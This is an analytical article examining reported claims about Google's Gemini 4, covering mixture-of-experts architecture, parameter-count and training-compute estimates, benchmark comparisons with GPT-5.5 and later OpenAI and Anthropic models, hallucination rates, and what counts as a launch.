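Horsey's article suggests how the two models could have been confused. He called 3.5 Pro a "critical testing platform" for features intended for Gemini 4. If the video made the same point, the testers may have been using 3.5 Pro and treating the results as a preview of its successor. Someone could then easily have reported that Gemini 4 itself is good at SVG drawings. This is speculation, but it doesn't assume that anyone made anything up.

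The other possibility is that Google was already showing people an early Gemini 4 checkpoint. Pre-training may have been well advanced by 29 July, and engineers can briefly post-train a checkpoint from an unfinished run to see how the model is developing. Google would then have had to show the public this rough version while still struggling to finish 3.5 Pro.

Later reports confirm that early versions of Argon existed before the launch, but not that any existed in July. IT之家's *谷歌Gemini 4“Argon”即将发布，消息称内部测试“Carbon”新版本* (2026) summarizes an October story by Business Insider, which drew on internal documents and screenshots. According to that story, Google's staff had tested early versions of Argon and mostly liked them, though some found that they struggled with certain coding tasks and were only about as good as the older Claude Opus 5. A September research paper on a system called Cogentic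 also names an early version of Argon, so the model was usable for research by then. Argon launched 63 days after Horsey's article, so a rough version may well have existed by the end of July, but that would not show that anyone outside Google could use it.

The Business Insider documents show that the model Google released as Argon was called "Barium-B" inside the company. A tester who saw that name in July would have needed inside information or a guess to connect it with Gemini 4. 新智元 described the September entry as the first Gemini 4 checkpoint on Arena. If that is correct, nobody had used Gemini 4 there in July, but the outlet could easily have missed an earlier entry under another name.

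The model Horsey described could also have been an unreleased Flash model. Google launched Gemini 3.7 Flash in August, so it was probably testing that model at the end of July. A small, fast model that draws well but reasons less well than GPT-5.5 would match the description.

The test results do little to show whether the model was 3.5 Pro or an early Gemini 4. By Bayes' rule, the odds of one explanation over another after seeing evidence equal the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio of the evidence's probability under each explanation. Good drawings are about as likely from 3.5 Pro as from an early Gemini 4, so the ratio is close to 1. Weak reasoning doesn't help either, since testers had reported it in 3.5 Pro and it would be unsurprising in an unfinished Gemini 4. Someone who thought 3.5 Pro was four times as likely before seeing the results should still think it about four times as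 likely afterward.

The remaining evidence, what people knew about Google's plans, favors 3.5 Pro. Google had confirmed that 3.5 Pro was in testing, and outsiders had reported seeing it, while identifying the model as an early Gemini 4 requires several further assumptions. Comparing 3.5 Pro's drawings with those from July would make the model easier to identify, but Google had not released 3.5 Pro by 30 September, when Artificial Analysis described Argon as the company's first proprietary model above the Flash class in more than seven months.

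## Model size: multi-trillion parameters and selective activation

Horsey's first two claims are that Gemini 4 has a "multi-trillion parameter" architecture and that it uses "selective activation". Testers can judge a model's drawings but can't see how many parameters it has, so these claims would have needed a source inside Google or a good outside estimate. The two claims are connected because running a model with trillions of parameters would be extremely expensive if every parameter took part in every calculation, so developers use designs that leave most of them unused in each calculation.

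### How mixture-of-experts works

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. A standard layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then processes each token separately. In a dense model, every token goes through all the parameters of every layer. A mixture-of-experts model replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and adds a router to choose among them.

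For each token, the layer works as follows:

1. The token arrives as a list of numbers, *x*. The router multiplies *x* by its own parameters to get a score for every expert.
2. The router keeps the *k* experts with the highest scores.
3. It converts their scores into weights, so that a higher score gives a larger weight.
4. Each chosen expert processes *x*, while the others do nothing.
5. The layer multiplies each chosen expert's output by its weight and adds the results.

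*GeRM* (2024), a paper about a four-legged robot whose control model uses this design, gives the formula for the layer's output:

y = Σ G(x)_i · E_i(x), summed over all *n* experts

Here E_i(x) is the output of expert *i* and G(x)_i is its weight, which is zero for every expert the router did not choose. If the router picks experts 2 and 5 with weights 0.7 and 0.3, the output is 0.7 · E_2(x) + 0.3 · E_5(x), and the computer can skip the other experts.

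A model's total parameters are all the parameters it contains, and its active parameters are the ones it uses to process one token. Adding experts while keeping *k* the same makes the model larger without increasing the computation for each token.

The word "expert" is a little misleading, since nobody assigns the experts subjects such as law or chemistry; they develop together with the router during pre-training. The router selects experts separately for each token in every layer, so a single paragraph can use most of the model.

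### A worked example

Google does publish the sizes of its Gemma models, which anyone can download. Gemma 4 26B is a mixture-of-experts model with 30 layers. According to NVIDIA (2026), the router chooses eight of 128 experts for each token, and one additional shared expert processes every token. NVIDIA's page for a compressed version lists 25.2 billion total parameters, of which 3.8 billion, or about 15%, are active.

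The active share of parameters is higher than the 6.25% implied by eight of 128 experts because every token also uses parts such as attention and the shared expert. If *R* is the number of parameters in the selectable experts and *S* is the number in everything else, both in billions, then *S* + *R* = 25.2 and *S* + *R*/16 = 3.8, which gives *R* ≈ 22.8 and *S* ≈ 2.4. Each token therefore uses about 1.4 billion parameters from the selectable experts, plus the 2.4 billion that are always active. The 30 layers contain 3,840 selectable experts, so each has only about six million parameters. In any one layer, the router can select about 1.4 trillion different sets of eight.

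Gemma 4 31B is a dense model with 30.7 billion parameters, according to Raschka's *Gemma 4 Architecture and Benchmark Notes*. It has only about a fifth more total parameters than Gemma 4 26B, but it uses about eight times as many per token.

In Gemma 4 26B, choosing the right experts matters much more than weighting them precisely. *Training-Free Halving of Activated Experts in Fine-Grained Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) describes a preliminary experiment that altered the model's router and measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the model's average prediction error, so lower is better. Giving the eight chosen experts equal weights raised perplexity by 34%. Picking the experts at random raised it by 2,436%, to about 25 times its normal level, which shows that the experts are not interchangeable.

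### Selective activation was not new

"Selective activation" reasonably describes this design, though engineers more often call it sparse activation, the term used in *Primers • Gemma 4*, a technical guide to the Gemma models. Google had been using it in Gemini for at least a year. Its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes the 2.5 models as sparse mixture-of-experts models, which "activate a subset of model parameters per input token". Google's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes that model the same way, so anyone who had read either document could have predicted that Gemini 4 would use selective activation.

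Horsey may have meant something slightly different, since his mechanism varies the amount of computing, whereas a router that always picks eight experts uses about the same amount for every token. The number of tokens does vary, because recent Gemini models can produce a long stretch of reasoning before they answer, which Google calls thinking, and they generally produce more of it for harder tasks. That was not new either. *Gemini 2.5* explains that developers can set a "thinking budget", a limit on the number of tokens a model uses for thinking.

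### Training compute and memory

The distinction between total and active parameters has a large effect on the cost of training. Engineers measure training compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic such as one multiplication or one addition. For each token, an active parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction. Working out how to correct the parameters afterward takes about twice as much arithmetic. That makes six operations per active parameter per token:

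training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The formula leaves out some of the computation in attention, but it is accurate enough for rough comparisons. We can check it against Meta's Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits of AI scaling, lists the model at about 40 training tokens per parameter and 4 × 10^25 operations. At 40 tokens per parameter, the model would have trained on 16.2 trillion tokens, for which the formula gives 3.9 × 10^25 operations.

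A hypothetical model with 2 trillion parameters, 5% of them active, would have 100 billion active parameters. Training it on 50 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^13 = 3 × 10^25 operations. If all 2 trillion parameters were active, training would take 6 × 10^26 operations, or 20 times as many. The sparse version would need less computation than Llama 3 405B, even though it has about five times as many parameters. A "multi-trillion" parameter count is therefore very weak evidence of how much Google spent on training.

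All of the experts have to be in memory, because the next token may need any of them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) uses Mixtral 8x7B, an older open model, as an example. It uses 13 billion parameters per token, but a computer running it has to hold all 47 billion. The total is lower than the 8 × 7 = 56 billion its name suggests because the experts share the same attention parameters.

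The memory needed to hold a model's weights, or parameters, is the total number of parameters multiplied by the size of each one. At 16 bits (two bytes) per parameter, the hypothetical 2-trillion-parameter model needs 4 terabytes. Storing the parameters less precisely reduces this to 2 terabytes at 8 bits or 1 terabyte at 4 bits, usually with some loss of quality. Google's Ironwood chip has 192 gigabytes of memory, so even the 8-bit version would need 11 chips just to hold the weights. The system also needs memory for every conversation in progress.

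Mixture-of-experts reduces memory traffic less when many people use a model at once. Suppose a layer like Gemma's processes 64 tokens together, and each expert is equally likely to be chosen. The chance that none of them uses a particular expert is (15/16)^64, or about 1.6%, so the chips have to read nearly all the experts from memory. For a busy service, memory traffic therefore depends largely on the total parameters, while the amount of arithmetic depends on the active ones.

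### The numbers in circulation

Horsey gave no exact figure, and Google had not given one either. On 24 August, he wrote that details of Gemini 4's architecture "remain undisclosed", which seems to conflict with his description of that architecture four weeks earlier.

A much larger figure, 100 trillion parameters, had been circulating since at least January, when Xpert.Digital, a German business and technology site, attributed it to the "rumor mill". The same number had circulated about GPT-4 before OpenAI released that model in 2023. In *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, an article for the research group Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) puts GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, a figure OpenAI never confirmed. If that is about right, the GPT-4 rumor was more than 50 times too high.

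Gemini 4 is very unlikely to have 100 trillion parameters. If 5% of them were active, that would be 5 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* suggests that around 240 training tokens per active parameter might be best for a somewhat sparser design. At that ratio, the model would need 1,200 trillion tokens, five times the essay's estimate for all the pre-2023 data in Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. Training would take 3.6 × 10^28 operations, about 900 times as many as Llama 3 405B. Google could train on less data or repeat some of it, but would then gain less from the model's size.

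The price also counts against it. In 2024, Erdil estimated that a 100-trillion-parameter version of GPT-4 might cost $3,000 per million output tokens and produce only 10 to 20 tokens a second. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* lists Argon at $10 per million output tokens. Chips have improved since 2024, and a sparser model would be cheaper to run than a scaled-up GPT-4, but these changes would have to account for a 300-fold difference in price.

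A 10-trillion-parameter model is more plausible. Erdil pointed out that models would have been close to this size by the end of 2024 if they had kept growing as they did between GPT-3 and GPT-4. They shrank instead because companies had far more users to serve, and training smaller models on more data made answers cheaper, though it raised the cost of training. Under the same assumptions as before, a 10-trillion-parameter model would need 120 trillion tokens and 3.6 × 10^26 operations. That would be a very large training run, but not an absurd one for a company with Google's resources. Such a model is therefore possible, but nothing ties the number to Gemini 4 in particular.

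### Estimating size from price and speed

Outsiders often estimate a model's size from its price and speed. A larger model needs more arithmetic and more memory reads for each token, so it should be slower and more expensive to run on the same chips.

For example, Erdil estimated the size of GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, from its price and speed. OpenAI charged $10 per million output tokens for it and delivered 100 to 150 tokens a second. GPT-4 Turbo cost $30 and ran at no more than about 55 tokens a second, and the original GPT-4 cost $60. Erdil started from GPT-4's supposed size and used a model of chip performance to work out how fast and how cheaply smaller versions could run, assuming an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour. Allowing for OpenAI's profit, he concluded that GPT-4o was about an eighth the size of GPT-4, or around 200 billion parameters. He added that this could easily be wrong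 by a factor of two.

Estimates of model size based on price and speed are uncertain, partly because a price includes a profit margin that the company chooses and outsiders can't see. Speed depends on the type and number of chips, how many requests the company processes together, and how precisely it stores the parameters. A company can make a large model faster by spreading it over more chips, or make a small one slower by putting more users on each chip. Erdil also started from an unofficial figure for the size of GPT-4, so any error in that figure would carry over to the estimate for GPT-4o.

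Argon's price shows how misleading this method can be. At $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Argon cost a third more than Gemini 3.6 Flash. If price were proportional to size, Google's new flagship would be only a third larger than its previous small model, which would be strange after Pichai's comments about much larger base models. Google may have accepted a lower profit on Argon, run it on more efficient chips or made it much sparser than Flash.

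Even a reliable figure for the base model would not establish Argon's size. Developers often use distillation, training a smaller model to imitate a larger one's predictions. *Gemini 2.5* confirms that Google did this for its Flash-size and smaller models. Google could therefore have trained a very large Gemini 4 base model and sold a smaller model distilled from it. Artificial Analysis sorts open models into classes by number of parameters but proprietary models like Argon by price, presumably because it has no parameter counts for them.

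### A correction from Anthropic

People outside a company can seldom check their estimates of its models, but Anthropic's chief science officer recently commented on estimates of Claude. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, and that public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he credited rapid algorithmic progress, meaning training methods that get more out of the same amount of computing.

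Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of model sizes on the forum LessWrong, revised one of them the next day in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). He had guessed that Anthropic's Opus 4.x models had 650 billion active parameters and were trained on 120 tokens per active parameter, or about 3 × 10^26 operations. His new guess was 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, or 7 × 10^25 operations. To make this fit Anthropic's prices, he also had to change his assumptions about the number format used in training and how efficiently Anthropic uses its chips. The old estimate had seemed to fit the prices equally well, because several unknown quantities can change together and give the same result.

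Anthropic had made a similar correction before. The business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2025), said the company contacted him after he published an article and told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10^26-operation model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. Epoch AI estimated that the first model above that level was Grok-3, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in February 2025, and that there would be about 30 by the start of 2027 if trends continued. Kaplan's figures mean that most of the 2026 Claude models did not exceed 10^26 operations.

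Kaplan was writing about Claude's compute, not Gemini's size, and compute is only loosely related to size. A model trained on 50 trillion tokens with 10^26 operations would have about 330 billion active parameters, but its total could be 1 trillion or 10 trillion, depending on how sparse it is. Still, if skilled outsiders overestimated Claude's compute by this much, a large parameter count for Gemini 4 from an unnamed source deserves some suspicion.

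### Estimating size from what a model knows

Bojie Li's *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) estimates a model's size from how many obscure facts it gets right, without relying on price or chips. A model can solve an arithmetic problem it has never seen, but it can reliably give the year an obscure museum opened only if that fact is stored in its parameters. Earlier research suggests that each parameter can hold only about two to four bits of factual knowledge, so the number of correct answers gives a rough idea of how large the model must be.

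Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of difficulty, partly with the help of an AI model and partly from public databases, and removed 89 flawed ones. He then tested 93 open models of known size. Accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters, so he could use a closed model's accuracy to estimate its size. Total parameters predicted the scores of mixture-of-experts models better than active parameters did, which makes sense if the facts are spread across all the experts. The method therefore estimates total parameters, which is also the quantity in Horsey's claim.

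To check the method, Li left out each open model in turn and estimated its size from the others. Half the estimates were within a factor of 1.48 of the true size, but some were far off, such as the estimate of about 18 billion parameters for Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion. The 90% range for a single estimate runs from about a third of the central figure to about three times that figure. The range is probably wider for very large models, because only two of the open models had a trillion parameters or more.

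The method also underestimates models that often decline to answer. Li's estimates for Claude Opus fall from 892 billion parameters for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes the drop to more frequent refusals in the later versions, not to smaller models.

Li's paper has no estimate for Gemini 4. It also leaves out the Gemini 3.x models because Li used Gemini 3.1 Pro to sort the questions by difficulty, which inflated the family's scores. Its estimate for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 3 trillion parameters. The table compares this with other figures.

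| Model | Total parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 25.2 billion | Published |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 47 billion | Published |
| Llama 3 405B | 405 billion | Published |
| Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Published |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.6 trillion | Published |
| GPT-4 | 1.8 trillion | Unofficial figure |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.0 trillion (range 0.9 to 9.6) | Li's estimate |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.7 trillion (range 1.5 to 15.1) | Li's estimate |

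DeepSeek V4 Pro was the largest open model in Li's comparison, and it falls just short of "multi-trillion". Companies with more computing power than DeepSeek can presumably build larger models, and Google had announced that Gemini 4 would have a larger base model than its predecessors. Horsey's claim about Gemini 4's size is therefore probably true, at least of the base model.

The term "multi-trillion" is also not very informative, because it may describe an older Gemini model just as well as Gemini 4. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in 2025, more than a year before Horsey's article. If Li's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, his estimate implies a chance of about 70% that this model already had more than 2 trillion parameters.

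## What it means to rival GPT-5.5

A model's size is a poor guide to how well it works, so comparing Gemini 4 with GPT-5.5 requires other evidence. Horsey wrote in his headline that Google was trying to "rival ChatGPT", and in the article he named GPT-5.5 as the model whose reasoning Gemini 4 had not yet matched. "Rival" could mean anything from beating GPT-5.5 on every test to competing for the same customers. The comparison also depends on which OpenAI model people could use on launch day.

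### What GPT-5.5 was

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to paying ChatGPT users on 23 April 2026 and to developers a day later. Axios' *OpenAI releases "Spud" GPT-5.5 model* (2026) reports that the model was code-named Spud and came only a week after Anthropic launched a model. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5*, it was OpenAI's first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5. OpenAI had therefore already done something close to what Google, as Pichai told investors in July, still had to do.

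OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) sets the model beside Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were then the best models on general sale from Anthropic and Google. These are some of the results:

| Test | Kind of task | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Working from a computer's command line | 82.7% | 69.4% | 68.5% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Fixing problems in real software | 58.6% | 64.3% | 54.2% |
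| GDPval | Professional work from 44 occupations | 84.9% | 80.3% | 67.3% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Very hard mathematics | 35.4% | 22.9% | 16.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Abstract puzzles | 85.0% | 75.8% | 77.1% |
| GPQA Diamond | Advanced science questions | 93.6% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 41.4% | 46.9% | 44.4% |

OpenAI published scores for both GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 16 tests. GPT-5.5 scored higher on 11 of them, often by a lot, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the other five. Google therefore had a rival to GPT-5.5, in the loosest sense, two months before OpenAI released it.

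OpenAI ran its own models at "xhigh" effort, a setting that lets a model reason for a very long time, and warned that ChatGPT might give slightly different results. It also sold GPT-5.5 Pro at six times the price per token. OpenAI (2026) explains in the system card, its safety report on the model, that Pro is the same underlying model with extra parallel computing while it answers. Pro raised the FrontierMath Tier 4 score to 39.6%.

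Independent tests also put GPT-5.5 near the top. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index is a weighted average of its test results, and lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜* (2026) reproduces the 31 May ranking. GPT-5.5 scored 60 at xhigh effort, 59 at high and 57 at medium. Claude Opus 4.8 had already passed it with 61, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* credits GPT-5.5 with several records but finds that it had trouble telling what it knew from what it didn't.

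### OpenAI's newer models

GPT-5.5 was 97 days old when Horsey's article appeared, and OpenAI had already replaced it at the top of its range. On 26 June the company previewed GPT-5.6 in three sizes: the flagship Sol and the cheaper Terra and Luna. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5 at half the price. The series' release notes, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), are dated 9 July, and the software company Box lists the same release date for Sol.

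GPT-5.6 Sol had been OpenAI's best available model for 20 days when the article appeared. A Gemini 4 that only drew level with GPT-5.5 would have matched OpenAI's mid-priced model. On 24 July, Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of AI Models across Intelligence, Performance, and Price* ranked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first, followed by Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

Newer GPT models appeared while Google worked. Artificial Analysis' *AI Model & API Providers Analysis* records a first test of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. GPT-6.1 Sol followed at the end of that month, in the same week as Argon.

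### What a fair comparison needs

A claim that one model rivals another is only worth much if it meets five conditions:

1. Both models took the same version of the same test.
2. The tester stated the effort level for each model.
3. The result comes with the cost per task.
4. Readers know who ran the test.
5. The comparison includes the best competitors on sale that day.

Comparing scores from different versions of a benchmark can be misleading. The tasks in Terminal-Bench 4.0 are far harder than those in 2.0, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's score fell from 68.5% on 2.0 to about 4% on 4.0. Argon's 57% on 4.0 therefore doesn't show that it is worse than GPT-5.5, which scored 82.7% on 2.0.

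The Intelligence Index changes in the same way. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 57 in May and 30 in September. By September, Artificial Analysis (2026) had dropped GPQA Diamond, on which the leading models all scored about 94%, and added tests of difficult office work. It had also given more weight to tests with secret questions, because developers can train a model on public ones.

A model's effort setting can matter as much as the choice of model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced version 5 of the index in October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 35 at low effort and 58 at maximum effort, while the cost per task rose from $0.98 to $10.04. But more effort doesn't always help. On GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning about professional documents, Gemini 4 Neon scored 33.4% at high effort and 28.0% at xhigh.

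Cost per task is more useful than the price per token, since some models use far more tokens than others for the same job. Artificial Analysis calculates it as

cost per task = Σ wᵢ · Cᵢ / nᵢ

where Cᵢ is the cost of running test *i*, nᵢ is the number of tasks in it and wᵢ is its weight in the index. In September, Argon used 62,000 output tokens per task and GPT-6 Astra used 27,000. With a 50% launch discount, Argon cost $1.99 per task against $3.26 for Astra. At Google's standard price it would have cost $3.98, so its advantage depended entirely on a promotion.

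A company that tests its own model can choose the tests, the settings and the competitors. This gives its figures a bias that outside tests lack, though it doesn't make them false. The first scores for both Argon and Carbon are also of little help to someone choosing what to buy, because they are for models that only selected users can reach.

### Google's own comparison

Kavukcuoglu's launch post of 13 October included a table of Argon's scores beside those of Astra and Anthropic's Opus and Fable models. *Gemini 4 Argon benchmark* (2026), from the French news site Actu Alt Plus, counts 14 wins for Argon in 19 rows but gives Claude Opus 5.5 the best average in coding. The Stochastic Parrot's *Argon's Post Never Says Astra, Opus or Fable in Text* (2026) counts 13 outright wins, one tie and five losses. The two counts agree if the tie is treated as a win, which is useful because an AI system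 wrote the second article.

Google itself produced Argon's figure in ten of the 19 rows, according to The Stochastic Parrot. That leaves a fair amount of outside evidence, but the 14 wins are not 14 independent findings. The number of wins also depends on which tests Google included, and five more coding tests might have changed the result considerably.

The testing company Vals AI provided an outside check on one of Google's main claims. Argon came first on its combined score, the Vals Index, with 68.90, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 came second with 67.04. Google's table left out Sonnet 5.5, so it didn't show how close the result was.

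Sonnet 5.5 scored 56 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, ahead of Argon's 53. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Claude Sonnet 5.5 scores 56 on the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports the Sonnet result, which dates from two days before Google announced Argon. Two independent testers therefore ranked the two models in opposite orders, most likely because they were measuring different kinds of work.

### Whether Gemini 4 matched GPT-5.5

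Gemini 4 almost certainly surpassed GPT-5.5 by a comfortable margin. The index changed between GPT-5.5's score of 60 in May and Argon's 53 in September, so the two scores can only be compared indirectly, through other models.

One possible way to compare Argon with GPT-5.5 is through Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was three points behind GPT-5.5 in May and 23 points behind Argon in September. The wider gap suggests that Argon is stronger, but it could mislead. The later index gave more weight to long tasks on a computer, where GPT-5.5 had easily beaten Gemini 3.1 Pro, so GPT-5.5's lead would probably have grown too.

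OpenAI's later models offer a better way to compare Argon with GPT-5.5. Artificial Analysis scored Argon and GPT-6 Astra at 53 each on the same version of the index. If GPT-5.5 were better overall than Argon, it would also have to be better than Astra, a flagship OpenAI released more than four months later. That is hard to believe, because OpenAI had already described the mid-priced GPT-5.6 Terra as competitive with GPT-5.5.

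A new generation of models can have a much better overall score and still do worse on a test of factual knowledge. Argon correctly answered 50% of the questions on AA-Omniscience, five percentage points fewer than Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Whether it matched the best models at its launch

Argon was close to the best models when Google announced it, but not clearly one of the top two. LeMagIT's *IA : Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6.1 Sol et Claude Sonnet 5.5* (2026) describes a week in which Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all launched models that were hard to tell apart on paper. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5.5 (max with fallback)* gives Anthropic's flagship a score of 58, five points more than Argon, at $5.98 per task. Argon's page ranked it eighth of 223 entries, though one model can have several entries at different effort levels.

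The table shows how the leading models compared over the year. Scores are comparable only within the same version of the index.

| Date (2026) | Version | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 May | 4.0 | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 57 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Claude Opus 4.8: 61 |
| 30 September | 4.3.2 | Gemini 4 Argon: 53 | GPT-6 Astra: 53 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| 27 October | 5 | Gemini 4 Argon: 50 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
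| 28 October | 5 | Gemini 4 Carbon: 59 | GPT-6 Astra: 57 | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 |
| 18 November | 5 | Gemini 4 Neon: 61 (third) | GPT-6.2 Astra (second) | Claude Fable 5.2 (first) |

Argon was level with Astra on version 4.3.2 but seven points behind four weeks later on version 5, which changed the tests. Version 5 gave equal weight to four areas: coding, science, office work, and general knowledge and reasoning. Two of the added tests were FrontierCode 2.0, which measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's code change, and Terminal-Bench-Science, which contains 70 scientific research tasks. Argon led on only one of the nine tests, AutomationBench-AA, which covers routine work in business software.

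Argon also compared poorly on cost in version 5. At standard prices it cost $7.68 per task and scored 50, while GPT-6.1 Sol cost $1.27 and scored 55. Even at half price, Argon would have cost about three times as much. Someone choosing on the index alone had little reason to pick it, though a business that mainly needed the kind of work AutomationBench tests might have had reason to.

On 28 October, Carbon became the first Gemini 4 model to take first place on the index, but Artificial Analysis noted that only selected users had access to it. Carbon led on AutomationBench-AA, Terminal-Bench-Science, AA-Omniscience and HLE-Diamond, a refined version of Humanity's Last Exam. Those four tests make up 45% of the index. Carbon led Opus 5.5 by one point overall, so a modest change in the tests' weights could have reversed their order.

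### What the guessing rates measure

Part of Carbon's lead came from its willingness to admit ignorance. AA-Omniscience asks factual questions and lets a model decline to answer. Artificial Analysis reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of questions a model answers wrongly out of all those it doesn't get right:

hallucination rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + declined questions)

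In late October the rate was 4% for Argon, 11% for Carbon and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Argon's 4% applies only to the 52% of questions it didn't answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that Argon was wrong on 4% of all questions.

The test's overall score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Opus 5.5 scored 48 with a rate of 50%, which works out at about 65% right. The approximate results per 100 questions are:

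| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 |

Opus 5.5 gave the most right answers, while Argon was the least likely to give a wrong one. The better choice depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do. A lawyer checking a citation may well prefer Argon, but a wrong guess does little harm to someone trying to remember a film title. A model that declined every question would have a wrong-answer rate of 0% and be useless, so the rate should always appear alongside the share of right answers.

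The hallucination rate makes up 5% of the Intelligence Index. Carbon's rate was 39 percentage points lower than that of Opus 5.5, which gave Carbon an advantage of about two index points. Carbon led by only one point, so Opus 5.5 would probably have stayed in first place if the index had left out the hallucination rate.

These rates also depend on the version of the test. Argon's rate was 15% in September, before Artificial Analysis removed some questions and corrected others. Its share of right answers fell only from 50% to 48%. Comparing Argon's 4% with an older figure for GPT-5.5 would exaggerate the difference.

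### Gemini 4 in December 2026

By December, GPT-5.5 was no longer a useful standard for a leading model. Google was competing with GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2, both from November. Neon had the best results in the Gemini 4 family, and Constantin (2026) reported in *3x the speed and 60% of the cost* that it had replaced Argon in the Gemini app.

Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) gives Neon a score of 61 at xhigh effort, just above Carbon, which had risen to 60. Neon used about 15% more output tokens than Carbon but cost less per task ($6.44 against $7.76) because Google charged less per token. It took about 21 minutes per task on average, compared with 36 for Carbon.

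Neon did especially well on coding, long a weak point for Google. It scored 59 on Artificial Analysis' separate index for coding agents, while Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each scored 58. The one-point lead matters little, but Neon cost about half as much, at $6.86 per task compared with $15.47 for Fable 5.2 and $12.61 for Opus 5.5.

Other testers disagreed about how good Neon was. *Google's Gemini 4 Neon Takes the LiveBench Crown From OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026) reported that Neon came first on LiveBench 2.0 with 87.4%, while GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 tied at 84.9%. LiveBench, run by the company Abacus AI, has seven groups of tasks, five of them made up of long tasks such as coding, research and using a web browser. Faisal dated the data to 6 November, 12 days before Neon's launch, so this is presumably the date of the question set, not of Neon's result.

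*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) was less favorable, calling Neon an impressive improvement for Google, "but still overrated". GDPx is SemiAnalysis' own benchmark, with 206 tasks in 11 fields where the firm expects the best models to be most valuable, including chip design, biology and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first despite poor software engineering.

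Neon was therefore first, third or somewhat lower, depending on the kind of work. Google seems to be one of the three leading developers again, which few people would have said in July. These results don't show that Gemini 4 is the best model overall, and the ranking of the top models was changing every few weeks.

### The remark about weak reasoning

Horsey's remark that Gemini 4 reasoned less well than GPT-5.5 is hard to check because "reasoning" covers so much and Horsey didn't name a test. GPT-5.5 was far ahead of Gemini 3.1 Pro on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2, but slightly behind it on GPQA Diamond and on Humanity's Last Exam without tools. The choice of test could therefore change which company's model appeared to reason better.

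By late October the remark no longer fitted the Gemini 4 family. Carbon had taken the lead from Opus 5.5, which scored 68%, on HLE-Diamond, a benchmark split evenly between reasoning and knowledge questions. It was also first on Terminal-Bench-Science, ahead of GPT-6 Astra, which scored 63%. Artificial Analysis named complex reasoning as one of the main causes of Carbon's high score. But Astra had the best result on CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, with 72% in the October tests.

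The case for Argon is weaker. Its overall score shows that it could finish difficult work, but its best results were in office tasks and in acknowledging when it lacked an answer. It was not among the top three on HLE-Diamond when Artificial Analysis introduced version 5. But those three were much newer than GPT-5.5, so trailing them doesn't mean Argon was worse at reasoning than GPT-5.5.

The remark may also have been true of whatever people were using in July, which could have been an unfinished version or one running at a modest effort level. Opus 5.5 gained 23 index points between its lowest and highest settings, so the same model can look mediocre or excellent depending on the effort setting, which Horsey's article didn't mention.

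## What launch means, and when Gemini 4 launched

Whether Gemini 4 launched in August depends a little on what "launch" means, because Google publicly showed the first Gemini 4 model two weeks before most customers could use it.

### Four events that people call a launch

An announcement is a company's public statement that a model exists under a certain name, usually with test results and prices. People outside the company may not be able to use the model yet. Restricted access begins when selected outsiders can use it. General availability begins when any paying customer can use it, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's own software send requests to the model. Finally, the company adds the model to consumer apps, which require no programming.

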